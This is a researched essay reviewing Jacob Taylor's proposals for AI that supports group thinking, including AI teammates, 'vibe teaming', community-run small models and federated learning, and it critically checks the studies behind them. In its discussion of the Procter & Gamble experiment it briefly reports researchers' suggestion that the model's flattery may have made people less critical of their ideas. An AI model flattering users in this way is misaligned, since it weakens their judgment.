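# Jacob Taylor's essays on AI as a tool for collective intelligence

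## Team research and the first proposal for AI teammates, to 2024

Jacob Taylor is an anthropologist of team performance and a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a policy research organisation in Washington. Since 2024 he has published essays and working papers, several with co-authors, arguing that people should judge AI by whether it helps groups think and act together. The first proposed AI "teammates" that would support a whole group. Later ones covered "vibe teaming", his term for a way of drafting policy with colleagues and AI, then language models that communities run themselves, and most recently users' control over the information they give to AI systems. All of them draw on the idea of collective intelligence, a group's capacity to solve problems together, which can exceed that of any member.

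Taylor came to the subject through sport. According to Brookings, he represented Australia in rugby sevens from 2009, took a doctorate in anthropology at Oxford as a Rhodes scholar, and spent several years in Beijing studying and working with the local sports community. One of his preprints, on professional rugby players in China, links good joint play to social bonding through the players' sense of physical dependence on one another. In 2019 and 2020 he was a consulting scientist to Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST), a programme of the US military's research agency DARPA that set out to develop an AI teammate. He joined Brookings in 2020 to work on 17 Rooms, which he now co-chairs. Brookings and the Rockefeller Foundation run 17 Rooms, in which small expert teams, one for each of the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals, work out practical actions.

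Taylor had written about AI before the essays began, though not for Brookings. His 2024 *Curriculum Vitae* lists two articles on AI governance in Asia from late 2023, both for the East Asia Forum, and an April 2024 working paper on international AI governance for RIETI, a Japanese research institute. He also wrote a 2020 working paper for the DARPA programme on social intelligence in human-machine teams. The titles of his 2022 and 2023 Brookings commentaries refer to the development goals and group behaviour. In both the 2024 and 2025 versions of his CV, the first Brookings commentary listed with AI as its subject is the essay of May 20, 2024.

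### Measuring how well groups think

Psychologists often study collective intelligence with the hidden profile task, in which each member of a group holds a different clue and the group can succeed only by pooling them. *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* (Westby and Riedl, 2022) describes how groups tend to fail at it. Members discuss the information they all have and leave their private clues unspoken, partly because each assumes that the others already know the same things. Someone good at inferring what other people know, believe and intend should do better. Psychologists call this ability social perceptiveness, or theory of mind.

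The claim that groups have a measurable general intelligence goes back to Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*. They put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave each group varied tasks, such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and bargaining over scarce resources. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and they found the same for groups. In the first study, with 40 groups of three, a single statistical factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores across tasks, and the next factor for 18%. In the second, with 152 groups, the figures were 44% and 20%. Groups that scored higher on the main factor also tended to do better when they later played checkers against a computer (a correlation of 0.52, where 1 would be perfect prediction).

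Across both studies, members' average intelligence correlated only weakly with the group factor (0.15). Average social perceptiveness, which Woolley and colleagues measured by asking people to read emotions from photographs of eyes, correlated at 0.26. That correlation is real but modest, accounting for about 7% of the variation between groups. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored worse (−0.41), though only some of the groups wore the badges that recorded speaking turns. Groups with more women scored better, largely because women did better on the eyes test.

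*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and again found strong support for a general factor. How the group worked together, or its collaboration process, predicted the factor best, followed by individual skill and then the group's composition. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* (Engel, Woolley and colleagues, 2014) found the factor even in online groups whose members only typed to each other, where it explained 41% of the variation, compared with 49% in face-to-face groups.

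Much of this evidence comes from a small circle of researchers. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) reviewed 19 samples in *g versus c*, of which only seven were independent of Woolley and her co-authors. Every independent attempt to reproduce the factor failed in part or completely, while every attempt involving them succeeded. Most of the studies were also too small to detect the correlations they tested for. A 2024 study, *High-performing teams*, found no significant link between collective intelligence and any of Woolley's three correlates: social perceptiveness, turn-taking and the share of women.

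Taylor's AI teammate could be useful on a given task even if no general factor of group intelligence exists, because it would work on how members talk and pool what they know. The weaker part of his argument is the special importance he gives to social perceptiveness, where the correlations are modest at best and have not always replicated.

### Two agents on a ring

Taylor's own technical contribution is a simulation. In *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021) sought a mathematical link between what individuals do and how well the group performs. They used active inference, a framework from theoretical neuroscience in which agents perceive and act to reduce "free energy". In this model, each agent holds a probability distribution over where it might be, and free energy is the gap (technically, the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between that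 distribution and the one implied by the agent's model of the world and its latest sensory signal.

The world is a ring of 60 cells with two agents on it, A and B. Neither can directly observe its own position. At each step, an agent receives a one-bit chemical signal, on or off, which is more likely to be on in one region of the ring. It then picks the move (one cell left, one cell right, or stay) that brings its beliefs closest to the ones it is set to prefer, which place it at a target. Then it revises its beliefs in small steps that lower the free energy. Each agent has two targets, one private and one shared with its partner. The agents differ in their sensors. A's has a reliability setting of 0.99 and B's only 0.05, so B can barely tell where it is on its own.

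Theory of mind gives B a second source of information. B can see exactly how far away A is and which way A last moved, and it knows A's targets. An agent that stops moving has probably reached a target, so A's behaviour helps B estimate where A is and, from the distance between them, where B itself is. A parameter, α, sets how heavily B weighs this evidence. Kaufmann and colleagues set it to 0.2 for B and zero for A.

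Goal alignment instead reduces the weight an agent gives its private target. The strength of the agent's preference for each location becomes the shared part plus (1 − γ) times the private part. The agent pursues both targets equally when γ is 0 and only the shared target when γ is 1, the setting used in the aligned runs.

Kaufmann and colleagues ran four versions 180 times each: one with neither ability, one with each ability alone, and one with both. They scored the group by how closely the agents gathered around the food source.

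| Version | Weak agent | Group score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither ability | Slow and inaccurate | Baseline |
| Theory of mind only | Faster than baseline | No apparent improvement |
| Goal alignment only | Slower than with theory of mind | Better |
| Both | Clear improvement | Best |

Theory of mind alone had no visible benefit for the group. B found a target sooner, but it was about as likely to be the private one as the shared one. Goal alignment did improve the group's score, though this result is nearly built into the model, since alignment removes the only other target an agent might pursue. In the last case, which is more interesting, B needed both a shared goal and a way of learning from A to catch up.

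This is a toy model, and the researchers present its simulations as exploratory, meant to generate ideas rather than test hypotheses. They also warn that more theory of mind is not always better. An agent that relies too much on its partner can follow a confident partner to the wrong place, which they call "the blind leading the blind". They cite research on basketball in which members of expert teams attend to one another less than novices do, and suggest that social perceptiveness may matter most among strangers who meet for a few hours in a laboratory. This caution is relevant to AI teammates because most of the evidence for them comes from strangers who met for a few minutes online.

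### The 2024 essay

Taylor brought these ideas to a general audience in *The most important question when designing AI* (2024), a Brookings commentary. The question is how AI can enhance collective intelligence, and he offers it as a test for any AI system. He reasons that all biological intelligence is collective, from cells to neurons to societies, so collective intelligence can serve as a proxy for the interests of people and the planet.

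Taylor grants that machine learning has raised productivity in manufacturing and finance, but he thinks it has done little for the unspoken work of communicating and solving problems together, on which schools, hospitals and businesses depend. AI already shapes groups through recommendation algorithms on Instagram and TikTok, the allocation of gig work by Uber and DoorDash, and pricing on Amazon and Alibaba. He thinks these uses have "arguably" produced more atomization, extremism and exploitation than collective intelligence. He does not try to measure the effect, and the three complaints don't all clearly concern collective intelligence. A recommendation feed may well make a public worse at reasoning together, but a dispatch algorithm that exploits drivers can be seriously unfair to them without obviously making a group less intelligent.

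His alternative is the AI teammate, a system designed to improve how a whole group communicates and decides. He contrasts it with a "co-pilot", which helps one member. The design has three parts:

- a digital twin of each member, that is, a software model which tracks what that person knows and believes;
- a well-defined goal for the group;
- social perceptiveness, so that the system can compare the members' pictures of the problem and help to bring them together into a shared mental model, an understanding of the task and of one another that members hold in common.

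The last two are the abilities from the 2021 simulation, now moved from the members of the group into software that watches over them.

Taylor acknowledges that a product is some way off. Teams mostly talk, so an AI teammate would have to hear them, and he expects this to require always-on wearable devices, such as smart glasses or recording pins, instead of phones and laptops. This raises a problem of trust, since few people would wear a microphone all day for a company that sells their data. Taylor criticizes the present arrangement, in which technology firms and data brokers "extract and hoard" personal data. He proposes that individuals and communities own their data and manage it through cooperatives, unions or trusts. He also recommends federated learning, which trains a shared model while each participant's raw data stays where it is. In 2024 community control was still a list of options,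 without a worked example of who would run such a cooperative or what it could refuse. The following year he made it a separate proposal, based on small language models that he calls LocalMs.

### The evidence: 29 teams and a stolen artwork

The essay's case that AI teammates could work rests mainly on one study, by Westby and Riedl of Northeastern University. Taylor was not a neutral reader of the study. He writes that a "recently proposed" model of collective intelligence informed it, but doesn't mention that he co-wrote that model. His 2024 CV also lists a forthcoming Brookings paper with Riedl on AI and collaboration, which his 2025 CV omits. These ties are a reason to check the numbers in the original study, though they don't make it wrong.

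Westby and Riedl used data from 145 people they had recruited online and sorted into 29 teams of five. Each team had five minutes of text chat to work out the culprit, target and day of an art heist. Each of these three questions had five possible answers and six clues. Everyone received one of the clues, and each member received a different one of the other five. Together the clues made the answer obvious. They also varied who could message whom, using all 21 ways of connecting five people, so some players could talk to four teammates and others to only one. They analyzed the question about the culprit, which 66.2% of the players answered correctly.

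The teams played without AI. Afterwards, Westby and Riedl built a software agent for each player and gave it the player's clues and the messages the player had sent and received. People had first coded each message by hand as a strong no, maybe no, maybe yes or strong yes for each suspect. A language model could do that step today. Each agent kept one probability distribution over the five suspects for its own player and another for each teammate in contact with that player. It updated them by Bayes' rule, adjusted so that a message had less effect on an answer that already looked likely. To reach a verdict, the agent raised each teammate's distribution to a power α between 0 and 1, then multiplied the results by its own player's distribution. With α at 0, the agent ignored the teammates, and with α at 1, it gave each of them as much weight as its own player. The best results came with α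 at 0.95.

The agents identified the culprit 77.2% of the time. In a further simulation, each agent could pass on one message from the chat to each of its contacts, choosing the one that would bring the contact's estimated beliefs closest to its own.

| | Correct answers | Gain over people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 66.2% | |
| Agents | 77.2% | 11.0 points |
| Agents, each passing on a random message | 79.0% | 12.8 points |
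| Agents, each passing on a chosen message | 82.1% | 15.9 points |

These are the sources of two figures in the Brookings essay, where Taylor writes that digital twins outperformed human teams by 11% and that simulated interventions improved human performance by 16%. His 2026 working paper correctly gives both gains in percentage points. The relative improvements would be about 17% and 24%, so the essay's wording, read literally, understates them.

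The essay oversells the study in another respect. The 16 points are the difference between people working alone and agents that also exchange messages. Most of that difference comes from replacing the people's answers with the software's. The messages add 4.9 points, of which a randomly chosen message would have supplied 1.8. Both gains are simulated, because no person in the experiment received an AI's message, so the study cannot show that anyone's answer improved. Taylor's illustration, in which the AI suggests that Player A ask Player C for evidence, is also a different kind of intervention from the forwarded messages that Westby and Riedl simulated.

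Another weakness of the 77.2% figure is that Westby and Riedl searched for the settings that made the agents most accurate on these same 29 teams. With settings fitted to match people's actual decisions, accuracy was 72.8%, a gain of 6.6 points. A fair test would fix the settings before trying them on new teams.

Taylor describes Westby and Riedl's measure as a 170% improvement over traditional ways of assessing social perceptiveness, which is accurate but easy to misread. The measure scores how informative a player's messages should be to the people who receive them. After the first quarter of a team's messages, it explained about 8% of the variation in team performance, while the traditional eyes test explains at most about 3%. Going from 3% to 8% is an increase of roughly 170%, but it leaves about 92% of the variation unexplained. The 3% also comes from pooled data on 1,356 groups, and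 the 8% from 29 teams doing one task. The eyes test is a weak baseline, too. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, from 2025, cites research suggesting that many people score near the test's maximum, which makes it poor at telling them apart. Still, a measure that works from the chat while the team is still talking is useful, and an AI teammate would need something like it to know when to step in.

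Players with more chat partners did worse, even though they had access to more clues, while the agents did best in those positions. Taylor mentions this result only in passing, but it may be the most important one for his proposal. People were failing to absorb what their teammates told them. This is good evidence that software could help people pool information, but it is also a reason to doubt the simulated remedy, because a message from an AI teammate is one more message to absorb. Only an experiment in which people receive such messages could show which effect is larger.

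### From chat teams to cities and organs

Taylor also suggests that the same design could "theoretically" serve any collective, given enough data and knowledge of the field. A city could have a digital twin for each neighbourhood, and the system would identify chances for neighbourhoods to share what they know about heat waves or waste. Digital twins of the body's organs could improve the timing of communication between the organs.

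The mathematics offers some support for this. Kaufmann and colleagues describe their approach as relevant to any composite system, and a 2022 editorial, *Applying the Free Energy Principle to Complex Adaptive Systems*, welcomed the model as a possible way to simulate collective intelligence at many scales. But showing that a formalism can describe a city is far from showing that a tool built on it would help the city. *As One and Many*, a 2025 paper on groups in active inference, reports no earlier work that had reconstructed an emergent group's model of the world or compared it with its members' models.

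The heist task also has features that a city lacks. It has one right answer, which everybody wants to find and which becomes obvious once the clues are shared. Neighbourhoods that argue over where to put a waste plant may know all the same facts and still disagree, because each wants it built elsewhere. In the 2021 simulation the experimenters dealt with conflicting goals by setting γ to 1, but software cannot resolve a city council's conflicts that way. It is also unclear whose beliefs a neighbourhood's twin would represent when the residents disagree. And Kaufmann and colleagues expected theory of mind to become impractical when there are too many others to keep track of. The narrower use, in which one district learns that another has already solved its problem with heat shelters, is much closer to a hidden profile and looks more promising.

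Organs are an even harder case. Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor built their model because people differ from cells and neurons, which have far less freedom to pursue their own goals and seem to stay coordinated through comparatively simple regulation. A kidney doesn't hold private information that it could fail to share. Software that models organs and warns a doctor when they lose coordination might be medically valuable, but that would depend on physiology, and the performance of 29 chat teams has no bearing on it.

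## Vibe teaming: drafting policy with colleagues and AI, 2025

*Vibe teaming* (Taylor and Krishna, 2025), a Brookings working paper from June, describes a method in which people talk a problem through, AI drafts a document from the transcript, and the people revise it. A group could try this right away with a phone and ChatGPT, whereas the AI teammate in Taylor's 2024 essay was still some way from being a product.

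The name "vibe teaming" adapts "vibe coding", a term the software engineer Andrej Karpathy coined in February 2025. A vibe coder tells an AI model in ordinary language what a program should do, lets the model write the code, and responds to the result. Vibe coding involves one person and one machine, and Taylor and his co-author, Kershlin Krishna, wondered whether a group could work the same way. Taylor told Ren (2025), in the Brookings interview *Why humans matter most in the age of AI*, that the two sat in front of a phone and talked about a slide presentation they needed. They gave a transcript of the 20-minute conversation to a model, which quickly drafted the slides.

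Their argument is that colleagues who don't have to take notes or write first drafts can spend more time thinking together. For a theory of how AI might help, they turn to Riedl and De Cremer (2025), in *AI for collective intelligence*, a journal editorial whose first author also worked on the art heist study. It names three functions that AI could support:

- collective memory, meaning what the group knows and who knows it, which AI can organize and bring to the surface;
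- collective attention, meaning what the group is focused on, which AI can help to synchronize;
- collective reasoning, meaning how the group weighs its options, where AI can draw out different perspectives and help to align priorities.

The scheme builds on an earlier psychological model from *Understanding Collective Intelligence*, an editorial that reviews other people's research and reports no experiment. Taylor and Krishna didn't measure any of the three functions. A transcript clearly helps a group remember what it said, but it is harder to know whether an AI draft improves the group's attention or reasoning. Taylor told Ren that tying such tools to measurable outcomes was "the next frontier".

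The AI also does less here than in the 2024 proposal. It doesn't join the conversation or track what each person believes, and it can't notice a clue that nobody has mentioned. The working paper calls it a teammate, but its job is closer to that of a fast secretary. Whoever asks the questions has to draw out what people know.

### Ninety minutes on extreme poverty

In April 2025, Taylor and Krishna demonstrated the method on the first target of the Sustainable Development Goals, which is to end extreme poverty by 2030. Their expert was Homi Kharas, a Brookings economist who has worked on poverty for more than 40 years.

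| Minutes | People | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Taylor, Krishna, Kharas | Interview, with AI transcription |
| 5 | Taylor, Krishna | A customized model drafts a strategy from the transcript |
| 10 | Taylor, Krishna | Questioning the model and revising the draft |
| 15 | Taylor, Krishna, Kharas | Review meeting, again with AI transcription |
| 30 | Taylor, Krishna | Final revision, and conversion into a commentary |

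In the interview they asked Kharas why existing solutions had not worked, what a fresh strategy would look like, what it would cost and who should pay. They then gave the transcript to a version of ChatGPT that they had set up beforehand to write strategies in five steps:

1. Diagnose the problem, including the current trend and where the shortfall is concentrated.
2. Identify the institutional and political constraints.
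3. Choose three to five proven interventions that match those constraints and could work at scale.
4. Estimate the cost, and assign who pays and who delivers.
5. Set a timetable, and write messages for decision-makers, funders and citizens.

They questioned the model for ten minutes about policy detail, political feasibility, implementation and communication. In the second meeting with Kharas, they looked for gaps and mistakes, and afterward they fed the transcript back into the model.

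The resulting strategy starts from the roughly 700 million people who live on less than $2.15 a day, increasingly in places that economic growth has bypassed, such as northern Nigeria, eastern Congo and South Sudan. According to the strategy, the obstacles are mostly political or a matter of attitudes. In Nigeria, for example, the balance of power between regions hinders spending aimed at the poor north, and many donors still distrust giving people money without conditions. The strategy proposes five programmes costing $300–400 billion over five years, which should bring extreme poverty below 3% by 2030.

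| Programme | Share | Implied cost, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Digital cash transfers, mainly to women | 40% | 120–160 |
| Rural zones with joint investment in farming or crafts | 20% | 60–80 |
| Guaranteed jobs, run by local groups | 15% | 45–60 |
| Small grants and training for entrepreneurs | 10% | 30–40 |
| Food supplements and vaccines in fragile states | 15% | 45–60 |

The total is hard to check. *Vibe teaming to end extreme poverty globally* (2025), a Brookings commentary that also came out of the session, describes the sum as the rough cost of ending extreme poverty through cash transfers, with a margin for the other programmes. But the budget gives only 40% to cash, so the margin is larger than the cash transfers themselves. Spread over 700 million people, the cash comes to 9 to 13 cents per person per day. Whether that is enough depends on local prices and on how far below the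 poverty line people live, and neither publication shows the calculation.

The ninety minutes are elapsed time. The participants' combined time was just under four hours, and the Brookings commentary puts the total for all three authors at under five. They guess that a traditional approach would have taken at least ten times as long. The comparison leaves out the several weeks of experiments behind the method, though a team reusing it would not have to repeat them. A large saving seems plausible, but nobody timed a traditional approach.

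### Who judged the strategy

Judgments of the strategy's quality came mostly from the people who wrote it. Kharas reviewed the drafts, and Ren also helped to review the text before publication. Taylor told Ren that the team considered the result "Brookings-grade" and that one Brookings colleague, whom he didn't name, thought it compared favourably with anything the World Bank had published on the topic. Taylor called it world-class work "by all accounts", but the only outside account he gave was that colleague's. No independent expert graded the strategy without knowing how it was made.

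Taylor and Krishna say they did not set out to benchmark the method, which is reasonable for a first demonstration. They therefore did not compare it with Kharas writing alone, the model working alone, or an ordinary team. A comparison with the model alone would have been the most informative, because much of the strategy was already in print. The working paper's references include a 2023 proposal by Kharas and John McArthur for a fund to end extreme poverty, and a 17 Rooms note from the same year on using a global fund to expand digital cash transfers. The commentary states that it does not aim to offer new solutions. A model with access to those papers might have produced something similar without the interview. Taylor and Krishna report that drafts were better when the model had a transcript of a real expert conversation. This seems likely, but they don't publish a draft made without one.

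### The Procter & Gamble experiment

For experimental support, the working paper relies on the 2025 version of *The Cybernetic Teammate*, a study of 776 employees at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. The published version (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) covers 791 because it includes 15 people who did not complete the final survey.

Between May and July 2024, the employees each spent a day in an online workshop developing ideas for their own business units, such as baby care or grooming. Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Expert evaluators scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI.

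| Condition | People | Quality gain, in standard deviations | Proposals in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no AI | 154 | Baseline | 5.8% |
| Pair, no AI | 230 | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| Alone, with AI | 155 | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair, with AI | 252 | 0.39 | 15.0% |

AI clearly helped people who worked alone. Taylor and Krishna write that teams with AI also did better than teams without it, but in the published analysis that gap is only about 0.15 standard deviations and could easily be chance (p = 0.24). Pairs with AI did not significantly outperform individuals with AI (the difference was 0.02). On average, then, people who already had AI gained almost nothing from working with a colleague, which is a problem for a method meant to get colleagues talking.

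Other results are more favorable. Pairs with AI produced about twice as many proposals in the top tenth as individuals with AI. This difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.061), and the focus on top proposals emerged during the study, so it is more a lead for further research than a finding. Pairs without AI tended to lean towards either a technical or a commercial solution, probably the one the more influential partner preferred. Pairs with AI produced a more even mix, though individuals' proposals also became more balanced with AI.

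The most relevant result for vibe teaming may be that people with AI picked their best idea less often than pairs without it, about 37% of the time compared with about 50%. Everyone had first produced five ideas and then chosen one to develop. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the model's flattery may have made people less critical, or that they knew less about the ideas they developed with AI. The result supports vibe teaming's opening step, in which people talk to each other before the model writes anything. It also raises a concern about the later steps, in which the same people judge a draft the model wrote.

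### Would the model have done as well alone?

The Procter & Gamble experiment had no condition in which AI worked alone, so it cannot show whether the people added anything to what the model could do. Studies that make this comparison have mostly had discouraging results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. People with AI did better than people alone by about 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by about 0.23.

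Whether working together helped depended largely on whether the people or the AI were better at the task alone. In one set of experiments, people classified pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. On tasks that involved creating something, as drafting a strategy does, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (an effect size of 0.19), but the difference was not statistically significant.

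Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*. AI agents searched the literature and extracted the results from 420 papers. As before, people with AI outperformed people alone, by 0.53, but fell short of whichever was better alone, people or AI, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. Combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, which is encouraging for vibe teaming, where the model transcribes and drafts while people supply the knowledge and criticism. But the analysis was exploratory, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

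Better models could make the problem worse. In the 2024 data, combinations did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger party, and AI is now the stronger party at far more tasks than it was in 2023. Poverty strategy is less clear-cut than bird pictures because it has no answer key, and Kharas may know things about Nigerian politics that nobody has written down. There are also reasons other than quality to involve people. Vaccaro and colleagues accept people alone as a fair baseline where law, ethics or safety rule out full automation, and someone surely needs to be accountable for a plan to redistribute $300 billion.

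The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI systems beat groups of either kind alone, because people and machines made different mistakes that cancelled out. Vibe teaming gives up much of this advantage, since the model writes from what the expert said and the expert then reviews the result, so neither opinion is independent. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) adds that human and machine judgments may agree because both rely on the same literature. In this case, Kharas wrote some of that literature. Vibe teaming might work better if Kharas and the model each outlined a strategy before seeing the other's.

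### Homogenization

Taylor and Krishna list several risks, including leaks of sensitive transcripts and the loss of writing skill. They also warn that models "converge rapidly on conventional answers", which makes a single strategy document dull. The larger worry is homogenization, in which people think and write more alike because many of them rely on the same AI models. Seventeen groups could each produce a good strategy and still consider fewer ideas between them than before.

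Doshi and Hauser (2024) showed how this can happen in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some had no AI, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Those by writers who could request five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (roughly, whether the story could become a publishable book), and the less creative writers gained most. But the stories written with access to AI were more alike, by about a tenth of the range of similarity scores among stories written without it.

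The Procter & Gamble data suggest the same. Dell'Acqua and colleagues report in an endnote that the AI-assisted proposals were more similar in meaning. They count it as evidence against homogenization that AI did not narrow the range between people's best and worst ideas, but ideas can vary as much in quality as before and still be less diverse in content. *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, a 2026 literature review, likewise concludes that AI can raise the standard of individual work but make the work as a whole less diverse.

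Vibe teaming's one real protection against uniform drafts is that people talk before the AI writes. The story writers could see the AI's idea before they began, and their stories became more like it. Kharas talked for half an hour before the model wrote anything. Groups that start from different conversations should produce more varied drafts than groups that start from the same chatbot, but every conversation then goes through the same five steps, which could reduce that variety. The strategy's prose also shows signs of the model's habits. At least eight times, it denies one thing in order to assert another ("We are not in a knowledge deficit. We are in a trust deficit."), a pattern for which ChatGPT is notorious. This is only a matter of style, but it remained in a text that had three authors.

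The working paper's remedies are better suited to improving one document than to keeping many documents different. Taylor and Krishna found that coaching the model, by revising prompts and settings, made its output less generic. But if many teams use the same coached model, their documents will also share its tendencies. Asking for more options may not help much either. In the story experiment, writers who could request five AI ideas produced stories nearly as similar to one another as those of writers who could request one. *Artificial Creativity*, a 2025 paper, argues that working methods need explicit mechanisms to preserve diversity.

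The proposed "bias audits" would involve checking a draft against dissenting data or showing it to someone new, which could catch a one-sided argument. Detecting homogenization would require comparing the documents of many teams, much as Doshi and Hauser compared stories, but the working paper doesn't propose this.

Expert review is the best of the three for accuracy, although it can miss errors. The Brookings commentary puts the theoretical cost of lifting everyone above the poverty line at about $100 billion over ten years and calls this 0.1% of global income, which is correct only if one divides ten years of spending by one year of income. Review by Kharas protected even less well against conventional thinking, because he was largely reading his own views, and a second poverty economist might well share them.

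A more promising remedy, which the commentary mentions, is to interview more people, including those who would receive the aid. The authors call this the logical next step and say they had not yet taken it. It would bring in views that neither Kharas nor the model is likely to supply. It would also require a different custom model, since the present one is set up for a single diagnosis and a single list of interventions, and has no step for recording disagreement among the people interviewed.

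## Community-run models and AI that links meetings to simulations, 2025 to 2026

Three people produced the poverty strategy in a meeting, using a chatbot run by a company. Taylor's next two essays deal with larger groups. The August 2025 essay is about who should own the AI models that communities rely on, and the December essay is about connecting what people say in meetings to the computer simulations that governments use.

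*Three principles for growing an AI ecosystem that works for people and planet* (Taylor, Kehler and colleagues, 2025) proposes thousands or even millions of "LocalMs", small language models that communities train on their own data and control themselves. Taylor's co-authors are Thomas Kehler, who runs the software company CrowdSmart, Sandy Pentland of Stanford and Martin Reeves of the BCG Henderson Institute. Taylor and colleagues think that governments and funders who want AI to serve the public have two poor options. They can pay for national computing infrastructure that may never catch up with the American and Chinese giants, or they can spread money across "AI for good" projects, many of which seem to lack a clear problem to solve. LocalMs would complement the large models, and Taylor and colleagues consider them technically feasible and inexpensive, though they give no costs.

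### AI as a social technology

Their first principle is to treat AI as a social technology. People wrote the text that language models learn from, and people rated the models' answers during training. Taylor and colleagues want policy to protect these contributions and value them fairly. They call the combination of human expertise and computing power "generative collective intelligence".

Kehler, Pentland and Reeves had introduced that term in May 2025, with John Seely Brown, formerly of Xerox, and Scott Page, a professor of complexity at the University of Michigan. *Amplifying Human Creativity and Problem Solving with AI Through Generative Collective Intelligence* (Kehler, Page and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which AI takes part in a discussion and also organizes what the group works out. People compare ideas two at a time, and software turns the comparisons into scores. Suppose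 ten people compare three spatula handles. Seven prefer A to B, six prefer A to C, and eight prefer B to C. The software gives each handle a score and treats the chance that someone prefers A to B as A's score divided by the sum of A's and B's, and likewise for the other pairs. The scores that best fit these preferences are about 0.47 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.17 for C. From them the group learns how strongly it prefers A, which it could not learn from a simple ranking.

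That paper also describes the nearest thing to a working LocalM. Biotech companies, insurers, patient groups and others used CrowdSmart's software to discuss a new design for their industry. The software hid their names from one another, ranked their ideas, and stored the discussion in a private language model that they could question afterwards. One suggestion that emerged was to treat healthcare as an asset class instead of an expense, which Kehler and colleagues present as a potential breakthrough. The participants' privacy policy keeps the details confidential, so outsiders can't judge the process or the idea. Kehler and colleagues also write that the model contains only information from the deliberations. This could be true only of the facts it draws on, because a model needs far more text than one discussion to learn fluent English.

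*From Individual Prompts to Collective Intelligence* (2026) describes a classroom exercise in which students first come up with questions about internet ethics without AI. They then consult AI twice, once for further perspectives and once for criticism of their analysis.

Kehler and colleagues took the phrase "cultural and social technology" from a *Science* article, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025). Farrell and Shalizi, who co-wrote that article with others, later defined a social technology more precisely in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) as a systematic means of reorganizing relationships among people. Markets, bureaucracies and democracy are older examples. They all rely on simplified summaries, such as prices or census categories, which leave things out and often help some people at others'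 expense. In nineteenth-century Chicago, a few broad grades of grain let buyers trade without inspecting every load. Grain elevator owners profited by mixing in just enough good grain to lift a poor batch into a higher grade, and farmers felt robbed.

Taylor and colleagues use "social technology" for something they hope to build, while Farrell and Shalizi use it for something that already exists and may do harm. Their concern also applies to a LocalM, which would be a simplified summary of a community and would represent some residents better than others. Farrell and Shalizi point out that statistical models give up accuracy in rare situations to gain it in common ones, which puts small groups at a disadvantage. This is a good reason to give a small community its own model, but minorities within it would then face the same problem.

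### Loyal to whom?

The second principle is that AI should be loyal to the people it serves. Taylor and colleagues want AI agents to act as fiduciaries, like lawyers or trustees who must put their clients' interests first. The clients would be individuals, teams or communities, and the agents would select data and train LocalMs for them. These clients can disagree, and the essay has no rule for deciding whom the agent should obey. For example, a resident may want her medical records kept out of the town's model, while the town wants the model to cover local health.

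Taylor and colleagues name Common Good AI, Pol.is, Deliberation.io and vibe teaming as examples of software that respects human agency. According to the essay's disclosures, Kehler co-founded Common Good AI but no longer holds a position there, and Pentland is a leader of Deliberation.io. Pentland is also affiliated with Loyal Agents, a research partnership between Stanford and Consumer Reports, though he has no formal governance role in either project. Since vibe teaming is Taylor's method, Pol.is is the only one of the four without a stated connection to an author. The essay is best read as a proposal by people building such tools, and it does not compare these tools with rival ones.

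### Combining models without pooling data

Small models would be more useful if communities could combine what they have learned. Taylor and colleagues write only that "privacy-preserving machine learning techniques" can help to do this, under the control of bodies such as trusts or cooperatives. They don't name a technique, but Taylor had recommended federated learning in 2024, and it would work roughly as follows:

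1. Every town receives a copy of the same model.
2. Each town trains its copy on its own computers. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output.
3. The towns send the changes to a coordinator and keep their documents at home.
4. The coordinator averages the changes and sends back an updated model for the next round.

Suppose three towns hold 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 documents, and training raises one particular weight by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. The usual method averages these changes in proportion to each town's data, which gives 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.20. Counting the towns equally would give about 0.23. The formula therefore also determines how much each town influences the model, and a cooperative would have to agree on it.

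Towns could also keep separate models and use software that puts a question to each one and merges the answers. The models could then differ in design, but someone would still have to decide how the software handles conflicting answers. Neither arrangement guarantees privacy, because weight changes can reveal some of the data used to compute them, and models sometimes repeat passages from their training text. Adding random noise reduces this leakage but makes the models somewhat less accurate.

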